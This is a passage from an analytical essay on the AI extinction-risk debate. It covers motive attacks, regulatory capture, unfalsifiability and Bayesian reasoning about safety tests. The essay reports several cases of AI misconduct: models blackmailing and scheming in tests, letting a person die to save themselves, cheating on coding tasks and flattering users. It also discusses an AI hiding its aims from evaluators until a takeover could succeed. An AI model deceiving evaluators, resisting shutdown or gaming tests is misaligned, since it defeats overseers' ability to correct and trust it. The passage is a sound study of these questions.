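*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in a review of the research. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators as open questions. The evidence on these institutional effects comes from cases rather than experiments. The paper also cites work by Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

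Most of the legislative record is evidence against a simple trade-off between addressing catastrophic risks and addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of talk about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, so the distraction argument has itself influenced what legislators attend to. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Newsom of California signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots, with protections for children, though nobody can know what else the state would have passed without the first bill.

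Britain offers better evidence for the critics. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects linked to catastrophe, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers explained that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institute thus gave up a present harm to concentrate on what ministers called the most serious risks, but those risks included fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. The US government had by then turned against anything that sounded like policing bias, so worry about extinction may have had little to do with the decision.

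Foundation grants provide the clearest funding figures. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings were widely reported, it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so this one may reflect earlier priorities, and the organization might have received more if the warnings had drawn less attention. But the increase does not fit the claim that talk of extinction was already depriving such groups of money.

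Competition for press space is harder to judge. An article about extinction takes space that could have gone to one about biased software, but that space might otherwise have gone to sports. Marcetic's essay on present harms came out in the same weeks as the warnings and opened by contrasting those harms with them. A fair count would have to track coverage of bias, surveillance and labor both in months when the warnings were prominent and in months when they were not.

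Narayanan, one of the best-known skeptics, had once made the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025, he wrote on X that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments had tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws, and he didn't think distraction had happened there either. He thought people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, beginning with Biden's executive order, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

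## Attacks on motive

Narayanan changed his mind about the effects of extinction talk. Many critics go further and say why AI companies engage in it, for example to make the public overlook plagiarism and bias. This is a motive attack, which rejects a claim because of what its author stands to gain or the group they belong to. Motive attacks confuse whether a speaker is trustworthy with whether their argument is sound, but dishonest people sometimes give sound arguments.

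### When interest matters

Suppose the shopkeeper from the earlier example, who sells bottled water, calls the old well unsafe and gives no reason. The neighbor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the water is bad. If the shopkeeper would give this warning 90% of the time when the water is bad and 10% of the time when it is clean, hearing it should raise the neighbor's estimate to 90%. If the shopkeeper is somewhat greedy and would give the warning 45% of the time even when the water is clean, the estimate should rise only to 67%. If the shopkeeper would give the warning 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 50%.

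A speaker's interest can be a reason to give their claim no weight, but it isn't normally a reason to think the claim less likely than before they spoke. If a shopkeeper who profits from such warnings says a well is bad, that makes the well more likely to be clean only if the shopkeeper is more likely to warn about clean wells than bad ones.

Even when the shopkeeper points to the pig farm, which the neighbor can check, self-interest may still affect which facts the shopkeeper mentions. The shopkeeper may have left out a thick layer of clay between the farm and the well, so the neighbor should look for missing facts.

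Essays about AI often mix claims that readers can check with claims they can't. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (December 2026) relay a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders can't examine those models, so they have to consider who is making the claim. The column also reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Anthropic's interest in looking impressive matters much less for that claim, because outside experts could assess it. They noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

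VandeHei and Allen's main argument also depends on trust. Businesses have usually fought limits on competition, they write, but Anthropic and OpenAI are begging for them, so "maybe we should believe them." Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column and added that perhaps the companies just want regulation "to cement their market position and block new competitors." This one-sentence objection comes without evidence, but it challenges a premise the column's argument needs, that regulation would hurt the companies. It would not answer Russell's example of the coffee robot, which does not depend on anyone's honesty.

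### Warnings as advertising

The simplest commercial explanation for AI companies' warnings is that a product capable of ending the world sounds powerful, which attracts customers and investors. AI companies do benefit when people think they are close to superintelligence, but a claim that helps sales can still be sincere. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy discussions often treat human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the engineers pursue it as an entirely serious goal.

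The warnings also have costs. VandeHei and Allen report Amodei saying that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This is expensive for a company in a race, though a cynic could regard the expense as advertising. In September 2026, news reports said that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing would name a backlash against AI as a risk to the business. Such a backlash could also be about jobs or electricity bills, but the filing suggests that Anthropic doesn't see public fear only as free publicity.

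### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known skeptical attack on motive is in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which sorts supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle introduced these terms in 1983 to explain laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. Andreessen applies the terms to Prohibition and then to AI. His AI Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and his AI Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source rivals. He says the Bootleggers usually win, and he cites the banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew larger.

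The "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory is a reasonable account of how laws go wrong and how a sincere campaign can end up serving a cynical one. But it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Alcohol ruined many lives in the 1920s, regardless of how much the bootleggers earned. Andreessen acknowledges that the danger may be real when he writes that Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right."

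He also concedes that it isn't enough to "simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and promises to consider the arguments on their merits. He argues that AI is code, which isn't alive and so can't want anything, and that the prediction of extinction can't be tested. Then he says he will question motives after all, and gives three explanations for the alarm. He says some builders of AI confess guilt to claim credit for something important, others "are paid to be doomers", and the rest belong to a cult.

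The second explanation undermines Andreessen's own sorting of people into Baptists and Bootleggers. If a salary turns a Baptist into a Bootlegger, nearly everyone who studies a danger for a living is suspect, including cancer researchers. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in the startups that he says regulation would shut out. He complained on a podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). His firm would lose from such a cartel, so by his own standard readers should discount that complaint, though they would do better to ask whether the proposed rules would create one.

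The scholar Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he wrote scathing annotations on Andreessen's essay. He pointed out that shouting "you're in a cult" does not answer the question of whether AI will kill everyone. He also followed a link in the essay about people "paid to attack AI" and found researchers already employed at Stanford who had studied both the benefits and the risks.

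### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", made the best-known official version of the charge on 14 October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his post accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. According to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), he was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing". The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*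 (Nolan, 2025). But neither praise for a company's character nor suspicion of it can show whether the rules it prefers are good.

Regulatory capture normally means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, considers the term wrong for AI because big business is "the father of the regulations" and has no need to capture them. Either way, the charge is partly about what the rules contain, which readers can check. For example, Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million, so almost every startup is exempt from them. This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic was using the law to crush small companies, though such a law could still burden a rival that grows large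 enough to challenge it.

The companies' lobbying also only partly fits the theory. Documents obtained by *TIME* showed that in 2023, while OpenAI's leaders were publicly calling for regulation, the company lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it wanted heavy rules to keep out rivals, though it might well have done so if it wanted only the rules that suited it.

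In September 2026, Sacks extended the charge from Anthropic's strategy to alarm about AI in general. He told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

The columnist Erick Erickson tried to supply the evidence in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He noted that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted the thread. The first three accounts to spread it belonged to people whose organizations receive money through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon had once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another investor. In a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted the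 thread, 76% were foreign.

The last figure means little, because most X users live outside the United States. The timing shows that Coxon spoke to a newspaper first, as people with news often do. The funding ties matter more, but they fit two explanations equally well. Tallinn and Moskovitz may be funding alarm to protect their investment in Anthropic, or they may have invested because they were already alarmed. Both gave money to work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, which favors the second explanation. Erickson also wrote that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but the company's own announcement named Tallinn.

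At the end, Erickson revealed that Claude had written nearly the whole column and had concluded that the evidence looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude is Anthropic's own product, but its conclusion adds nothing to the facts Erickson gave it. Erickson had asked it to connect them, and a language model can usually build a case from the facts that a user gives it.

The best point in Erickson's column, which doesn't depend on anyone's donors, is that Amodei asked for audits and did not mention product liability. An audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb, while liability grows with the harm a product does and could cost Anthropic a great deal. Here suspicion about motive helps a reader notice what a proposal leaves out. Sacks similarly wrote that the fixed costs of Amodei's 30 November plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses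 use. Legislators can address this objection by exempting such models, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too.

A reader can worry about regulatory capture and still accept that AI is dangerous. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, writes that people who want regulation to reduce existential risk have thought too little about how capture could make that risk worse. Ngo treats capture as a problem with regulation, one that would do the most harm if the danger were real.

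### The outside argument

Cegłowski's 2016 talk contains a more thoughtful attack on believers as a group. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems irrefutable. A listener taking what he calls the inside view judges that case on its merits, while one taking the outside view notices the visitors' robes, their remote compound and their speaking in unison, and concludes that they are a cult.

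Idle Words begins with the inside view, about a dozen objections to Bostrom's reasoning. Cegłowski then presents "The Outside Argument", a list of reasons to distrust the culture around AI risk, including the astronomical numbers of future lives at stake, the rewards for outlandish ideas and rich men's wish to be Batman. Under "Religion 2.0", he says that believers imagine an AI with the attributes of God, feel that they must act at once and need money.

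Cegłowski's best reason for taking the outside view is that clever people can make arguments that a listener cannot refute on the spot. He borrowed this idea from Alexander, who as a young man found every crank's history book convincing until he read the next one. Someone in that position has good reason not to act on an argument merely because it sounds convincing. The UFO example works because people know how such prophecies have turned out. Predictions about AI have no comparable record, and the features on Cegłowski's list are also common among people who turn out to be right. Campaigners for flood defenses, for example, believe in a coming disaster, urge haste and ask for money.

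The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the talk in 2017. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepts that signs of crankishness are some evidence against an idea. But anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many people had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost, and could have avoided the mistake by studying the engineering. The reply says that argument "screens off" this type of evidence, a term from probability theory for when knowing one piece of evidence makes another irrelevant. For example, once a person has fully checked a proof, whether its author wore a robe has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

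That is correct for an argument that the reader has fully checked. Cegłowski makes a fair point that most people can't do this for arguments about superintelligence, so the disagreement is largely about how far readers should trust their own judgment. Someone who understands only part of an argument can let the outside view influence how they judge the rest.

Andreessen uses the cult comparison with less care. He takes a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. His own essay would also fit parts of that definition, since it predicts a transformed world in which every child has an infinitely loving AI tutor. Agar and Vilaça, in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, offer a milder psychological explanation. They think the charisma of stories like *Terminator* leads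 people to worry too much about superintelligence and too little about climate change. But they grant that superintelligence is possible and leave open how much people should worry about it.

### "AI Safety Is Not a Corporate Plot"

In October 2026 Alexander called all of the commercial theories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

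Alexander supports the first point with the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics by his account, in which 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites people such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize it. This evidence refutes the claim that the fear exists only because companies pay for it. But Alexander goes too far in saying that people at the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, because he gives no figures comparing the two groups. He also says that Hinton had no tie to a major AI company, shortly after mentioning that Hinton had quit Google. Nor does his evidence refute Andreessen's theory, which already assumes that many of the worried are sincere.

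The second point is stronger, because a motive can't explain a belief that came before it. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, who did not work in technology at the time, discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race and hoped that AI developers could cooperate, much as he does now. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Alexander had also pointed out on Slate Star Codex that philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed this worry before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

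These dates are good evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears to sell a product. They are weaker evidence that the policies the leaders now propose are free of self-interest, because a person can be sincerely afraid for a decade and still prefer the remedy that hurts their own company least.

Alexander's own evidence shows both motives in one company. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a catastrophic arms race. He later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Sincere fear can also help a company attract worried researchers and donors, and it may persuade founders that the safest outcome is for their own company to win. This can happen without anyone planning it,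 because companies whose beliefs help them raise money tend to survive.

That makes the third point the weakest. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to win favorable rules, since it could lead to a ban, but companies sometimes do foolish things, and admitting danger can benefit them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a 2009 law that put tobacco under the control of the Food and Drug Administration. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the leading brand stay ahead. They may have been right about the company's motive, but cigarettes cause cancer whatever its reasons for supporting the law.

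### Skeptics and the tobacco comparison

Alarmed writers more often compare skeptics to the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to delay regulation, and oil companies later did the same with climate change. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked whether this could happen with AI. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which is meant to improve understanding, from politicized skepticism, which is meant to serve another purpose, such as protecting profits. He acknowledged that one statement can serve both purposes.

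Baum treated the tobacco strategy mainly as a possibility to guard against. In 2018 he found no advertising campaigns by superintelligence skeptics and few attacks on worried scholars. Of 45 projects to build human-level AI, only two dismissed the risks. He did see hints of political motives. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, because earlier hype had ended in funding cuts, and technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had reason to present software as harmless. But he said that skepticism might be correct, and he took no position on whether superintelligence was dangerous. He also anticipated the opposite strategy, in which companies express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise concern for the environment.

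Baum was less careful about Pinker. He suggested that Pinker might be putting his conclusion about human progress before the analysis, and then conceded that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. He would have done better to leave the suggestion out, since he had already cited a critique of Pinker's arguments.

There have been clearer cases since. In written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, Andreessen's firm wrongly stated that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. A firm with money in AI was telling legislators that a major reason for caution had disappeared. In August 2025 the firm and Brockman helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Baum had not found this type of expensive operation in 2018. Yet in November 2026 Brockman and Altman published a memo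 calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, so even a large donor's interests don't reliably predict what the donor will say.

Spending money to oppose regulation also differs from hiring scientists to spread doubt. The case against the tobacco companies rests on internal documents, including a 1969 memo with the line "Doubt is our product". Nothing similar is known about the leading AI skeptics. The comparison also assumes much of what it is supposed to prove, because the tobacco companies disputed strong evidence that smoking kills, while skeptics and alarmed writers disagree about the evidence on extinction itself.

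Some alarmed writers accuse skeptics of having ulterior motives and also disclaim the accusation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but write a few pages later that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. The newsletter essay *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* asks whether those who want to speed up AI deserve trust and have sound judgment. The question is legitimate because these people influence the US government, but the title makes it hard to take the essay as a fair inquiry.

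Alexander also questions motives. After describing Hinton's and Bengio's fears, he adds in parentheses that the third godfather, LeCun, "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". By mentioning the company, Alexander invites readers to attribute LeCun's opinion to financial interest. But LeCun held that opinion long before he founded the company, just as Amodei held his before Anthropic existed. LeCun worked for Facebook during much of that time, so his earlier opinion is weaker evidence of independence from financial interest than Amodei's 2013 statement. Still, a writer who counts early statements in favor of the alarmed should also look for them among skeptics.

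## Claims that no evidence could count against

An opinion that someone held before it became profitable is probably sincere, but if it stays the same for ten or twenty years while the technology changes almost completely, readers may wonder whether any evidence could change it. An unfalsifiable claim is compatible with every possible observation. Skeptics often say that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, and some skeptical claims are too.

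### Popper's test and a graded version

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out, an idea he made famous and traced to Vienna in 1919. He noticed that followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain any behavior. In Popper's example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun, and the astronomers who photographed a 1919 eclipse could have found that the prediction was wrong.

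A claim's wording alone can make it impossible to refute. No number of healthy years would refute "This well will make someone ill one day," but adding a deadline such as "within a month" makes the claim testable. Even with a deadline, a claim that something "might" happen isn't refuted if it doesn't. In September 2026 Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, and humanity's survival would not refute that statement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied with a firm prediction, which extinction would refute, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026). Survival would be only weak evidence for Marcus's view, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% also expects humanity to survive.

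Most forecasts about AI are matters of probability, so a graded version of Popper's test is more useful. It comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence:

odds on H after seeing E = odds on H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If the two are equal, the evidence doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis.

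Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new AI is dangerous, and the AI then behaves well in a test. A safe AI would have a 95% chance of behaving well. If a dangerous AI would have a 90% chance, perhaps because it hides its intentions, the laboratory's estimate falls only to 19%. If a dangerous AI would have a 50% chance, the estimate falls to 12%. Someone whose theory predicts good behavior from both safe and dangerous AIs therefore learns almost nothing from the test.

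Someone who thinks a dangerous AI would pass a safety test almost as often as a safe one should usually learn little from a failure. If a dangerous AI would pass 90% of the time and a safe one 95%, a failure raises the estimated chance that the AI is dangerous from 20% to 33%. If a dangerous AI would pass only 50% of the time, the same failure raises the estimate to 71%. Acts that a safe AI would almost never commit are an exception. If a dangerous AI would commit such an act in one test out of ten and a safe one in one out of a thousand, a failure raises the estimate from 20% to 96%, while a pass lowers it only to 18%. An alarmed writer can therefore consistently treat misbehavior as strong evidence and good behavior as weak evidence, but has to say which acts count and why a safe AI wouldn't commit them.

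Weak evidence can also add up. If a dangerous AI has a 0.9 chance of passing each test and a safe one has a 0.95 chance, twenty passes would lower the estimated probability of danger from about 20% to about 8%, provided the tests are independent. If a dangerous AI passes every test because it knows that someone is watching, the tests aren't independent, and the twentieth pass adds hardly any evidence to the first.

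How far evidence moves people also depends on how sure they were to begin with. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Those are odds of 199 to 1, so bringing Yudkowsky down to even odds would take evidence 199 times more probable if he is wrong than if he is right. LeCun's estimate of the risk is less than 0.01%, so bringing him up to even odds would take evidence at least about ten thousand times more probable if he is wrong. Both opinions are falsifiable in principle, but no ordinary finding will shift either of them much.

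### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The charge of unfalsifiability is most often made against Yudkowsky's September 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) goes through the book's reasoning step by step. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. Training for success produces a system that acts as if it wants to succeed, in the way a chess program defends its queen. But what the system ends up wanting may differ from what its makers intended, just as evolution favored people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream.

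Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans and would easily defeat them, since it could think thousands of times faster and copy itself in minutes. They therefore want a worldwide halt, with limits so strict that nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

According to Kraus, the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen in the world before anyone builds one. The first two are largely causal questions and the third is a forecast. Koçak and colleagues found that these two types of premise most often underlie such disagreements.

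The main claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. This is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it rules out a world that contains both such a machine and living people. But the only direct test is to build the machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

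### The case against the book

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the charge most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, and the halt that the book proposes would probably put them out of business. But they quote the book at length, so readers can check their account against the text.

Barnett and colleagues first object that the book doesn't test its theory on existing systems. They argue that because the theory concerns AIs made with present methods, there should be evidence of it in present AIs, yet the chapter on why AIs will have alien goals relies on invented dialogues and stories. They ask for a theory that has succeeded on earlier systems, and say it would be unreasonable to demand proof from a real superintelligence.

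The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six cases that they say a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests, several models let a person die in a constructed scenario to save themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behavior is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person.

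That reply is weaker than it looks. Humans have blackmailed, flattered, cheated and murdered, so a theory of "human drives" fits nearly any misconduct, which is the same fault its authors find in the book. The theory also fits some cases badly. S.K., who annotated the essay on the forum LessWrong, points to GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which it passed on to some of its users. Whether the drives are called human may not matter much either. One reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum thought a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, because people's preferences differ and are often selfish.

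Barnett and colleagues also write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". The absence of such plots counts against the theory only if the theory predicts them in present systems, which would make it falsifiable. The essay also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, and the two complaints can't both be entirely right. S.K. answers for the defenders that no present model could survive on its own or take over, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. That is a fair reason to expect no plots so far, but it also means that the defenders can't use the absence of plots as evidence for anything.

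The second complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares fit their theory to events afterwards. They did not foresee language models, or that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, yet they say their view was always compatible with both. They attribute a chatbot's friendliness to its makers training it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies of planning to poison the office, because a poisoner would also bring cookies.

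Yudkowsky and Soares are right that what a chatbot says about itself is almost no evidence of whether it is safe, because training would make a safe model and a dangerous one say much the same thing. The cookie comparison leaves out that people trust coworkers' cookies because they have eaten many batches from many coworkers without harm. Nobody has similar experience with superintelligences. Still, the comparison shows that a claim about a hidden motive needs its own evidence, because anyone can invent such a motive to explain any act of kindness.

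Collier gives better support for this complaint in *More Was Possible*. She says she worries about superintelligent AI, but she finds the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have alien values partly because engineers grow them rather than design them. But Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that engineers would design AIs by hand. If both methods lead to the same conclusion, the choice of method isn't evidence for it. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that superintelligence is dangerous whatever its design. That answer is consistent, but it means the book's chapter on how engineers train today's AI only illustrates the thesis and isn't evidence for it.

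### "One try"

The book's third disputed feature is its claim that people will have only one chance to get the safeguards right. On this account, engineers can test and correct an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but every safeguard must already work by the time it is strong enough. Kraus reports the book's comparison with a spacecraft, which engineers can test only on Earth before it has to survive near Mars.

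Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between AIs that are easy to switch off and AIs that could take over the world, because most technologies improve gradually and people make them safer as they go. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily switch it off but it is far too weak to take over. They argue that if AIs spend years in that middle range, people will see problems and fix them. They note that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any grand solution to alignment.

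Kraus also finds no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break. Collier thinks the whole argument depends on one, a sudden jump from AI below the human level to AI far above it, and objects that the book barely mentions the idea. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on such a jump.

He may be right, but only with a further premise. Even if an AI's abilities grow slowly, there will be a first point at which a takeover would succeed. An AI that understood its situation could behave well until then and badly afterwards, so years of gradual improvement might give no warning. Barnett and colleagues don't answer this argument. They quote the book's parable of young dragons that grow up slowly and roast their owners anyway, and object that dragons don't exist. A better objection would be that the AI has to recognize the right moment and hide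 its aims until then, and that weaker models should show early signs of both abilities, which researchers can look for.

### The comparison with theology

Finally, Barnett and colleagues say that the book's method resembles theology because it describes almost all-powerful beings that don't exist, supports its conclusions with long chains of reasoning rather than observation, and ends in a choice between salvation and extinction. They are criticizing the method, and they consider it unfair to call Yudkowsky a religious leader. A less careful essay from the Social Science Research Council calls the AI apocalypse "no different than the ones of yesteryears" and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of old anxieties. A resemblance between stories can't support that inference, for the reason Alexander gave in his parody about black holes.

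Long chains of reasoning are a more serious matter. Pinker had complained of them earlier, in a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen reposted as Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people worried about AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Each extra step does make a conclusion less certain. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, list four steps on the way to catastrophe:

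- AI will not stop at the human level.
- A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
- Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
- Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

A reader who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, ends up with 41%, which is well below Yudkowsky's 99.5% but still worrying. A long chain of steps can still be tested, and it has more places where evidence can bear on it. For example, Bensinger and colleagues support the first step with the claim that AI passed the best human Go players within about a year and kept improving, which could have turned out to be false.

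### What the defenders can say

Some true claims about unprecedented events cannot be tested safely. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody could safely test this with a bomb, so Teller's colleagues calculated the answer from nuclear reactions they had measured, and concluded that it would not happen. The calculation was convincing because it rested on well-tested physics, but no comparably tested theory explains how training gives an AI its goals. The case therefore supports the defenders' right to argue without a direct test, but it also supports the demand by Barnett and colleagues for a theory that has worked elsewhere.

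A commenter replying to Barnett and colleagues went further, calling it silly to answer a logical argument about the future by saying there is no empirical evidence. Logic can show what follows from premises, but not whether an AI will satisfy them. The commenter argued more persuasively that when researchers produce dangerous behavior in a laboratory, skeptics dismiss the setup as artificial. If only a real takeover attempt would count, skeptics are also asking for evidence that nobody can safely supply.

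Alarmed writers do sometimes publish forecasts that events can refute. *AI 2027* gave dates, and in *Quillette* in November, Pinker noted that the year its authors had thought most likely was about six weeks away. He is right that a dated forecast should be checked when the date arrives. But he brought up 2027 while discussing Alexander's estimate of the risk of extinction, and the authors meant the year in which AI would overtake human experts. The passage Pinker quotes puts the extermination in mid-2030. The most likely year can also be improbable. If forecasters give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, but they still see an 80% chance that the event won't happen then. Pinker does add that their median dates were later.

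Other alarmed forecasts are much harder to refute. Bensinger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. A skeptic would have to wait until about 2045 to show that such AI had not arrived, and even that would count only moderately against the forecast.

Refuting the book doesn't refute everyone who is worried. Barnett and colleagues call it the closest thing to a canonical case, but according to Collier, most AI safety researchers have important disagreements with MIRI, especially over whether AI ability will jump suddenly. Many expect several competing AIs to become more powerful over years, with chances to catch them misbehaving. Their case depends little on the "one try" premise, so an essay that used the premise's failure against them would be attacking a weak man.

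GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and talk of an AI bubble followed. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes how this put the alarmed on the defensive. A single disappointing product is quite likely whether or not progress is about to slow down, so it should not have changed anyone's opinion much, though keeping the same opinion can look like a refusal to learn. Alarmed writers kept theirs, which turned out fairly well for them because AI improved a great deal over the following year.

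### What models did in 2025 and 2026

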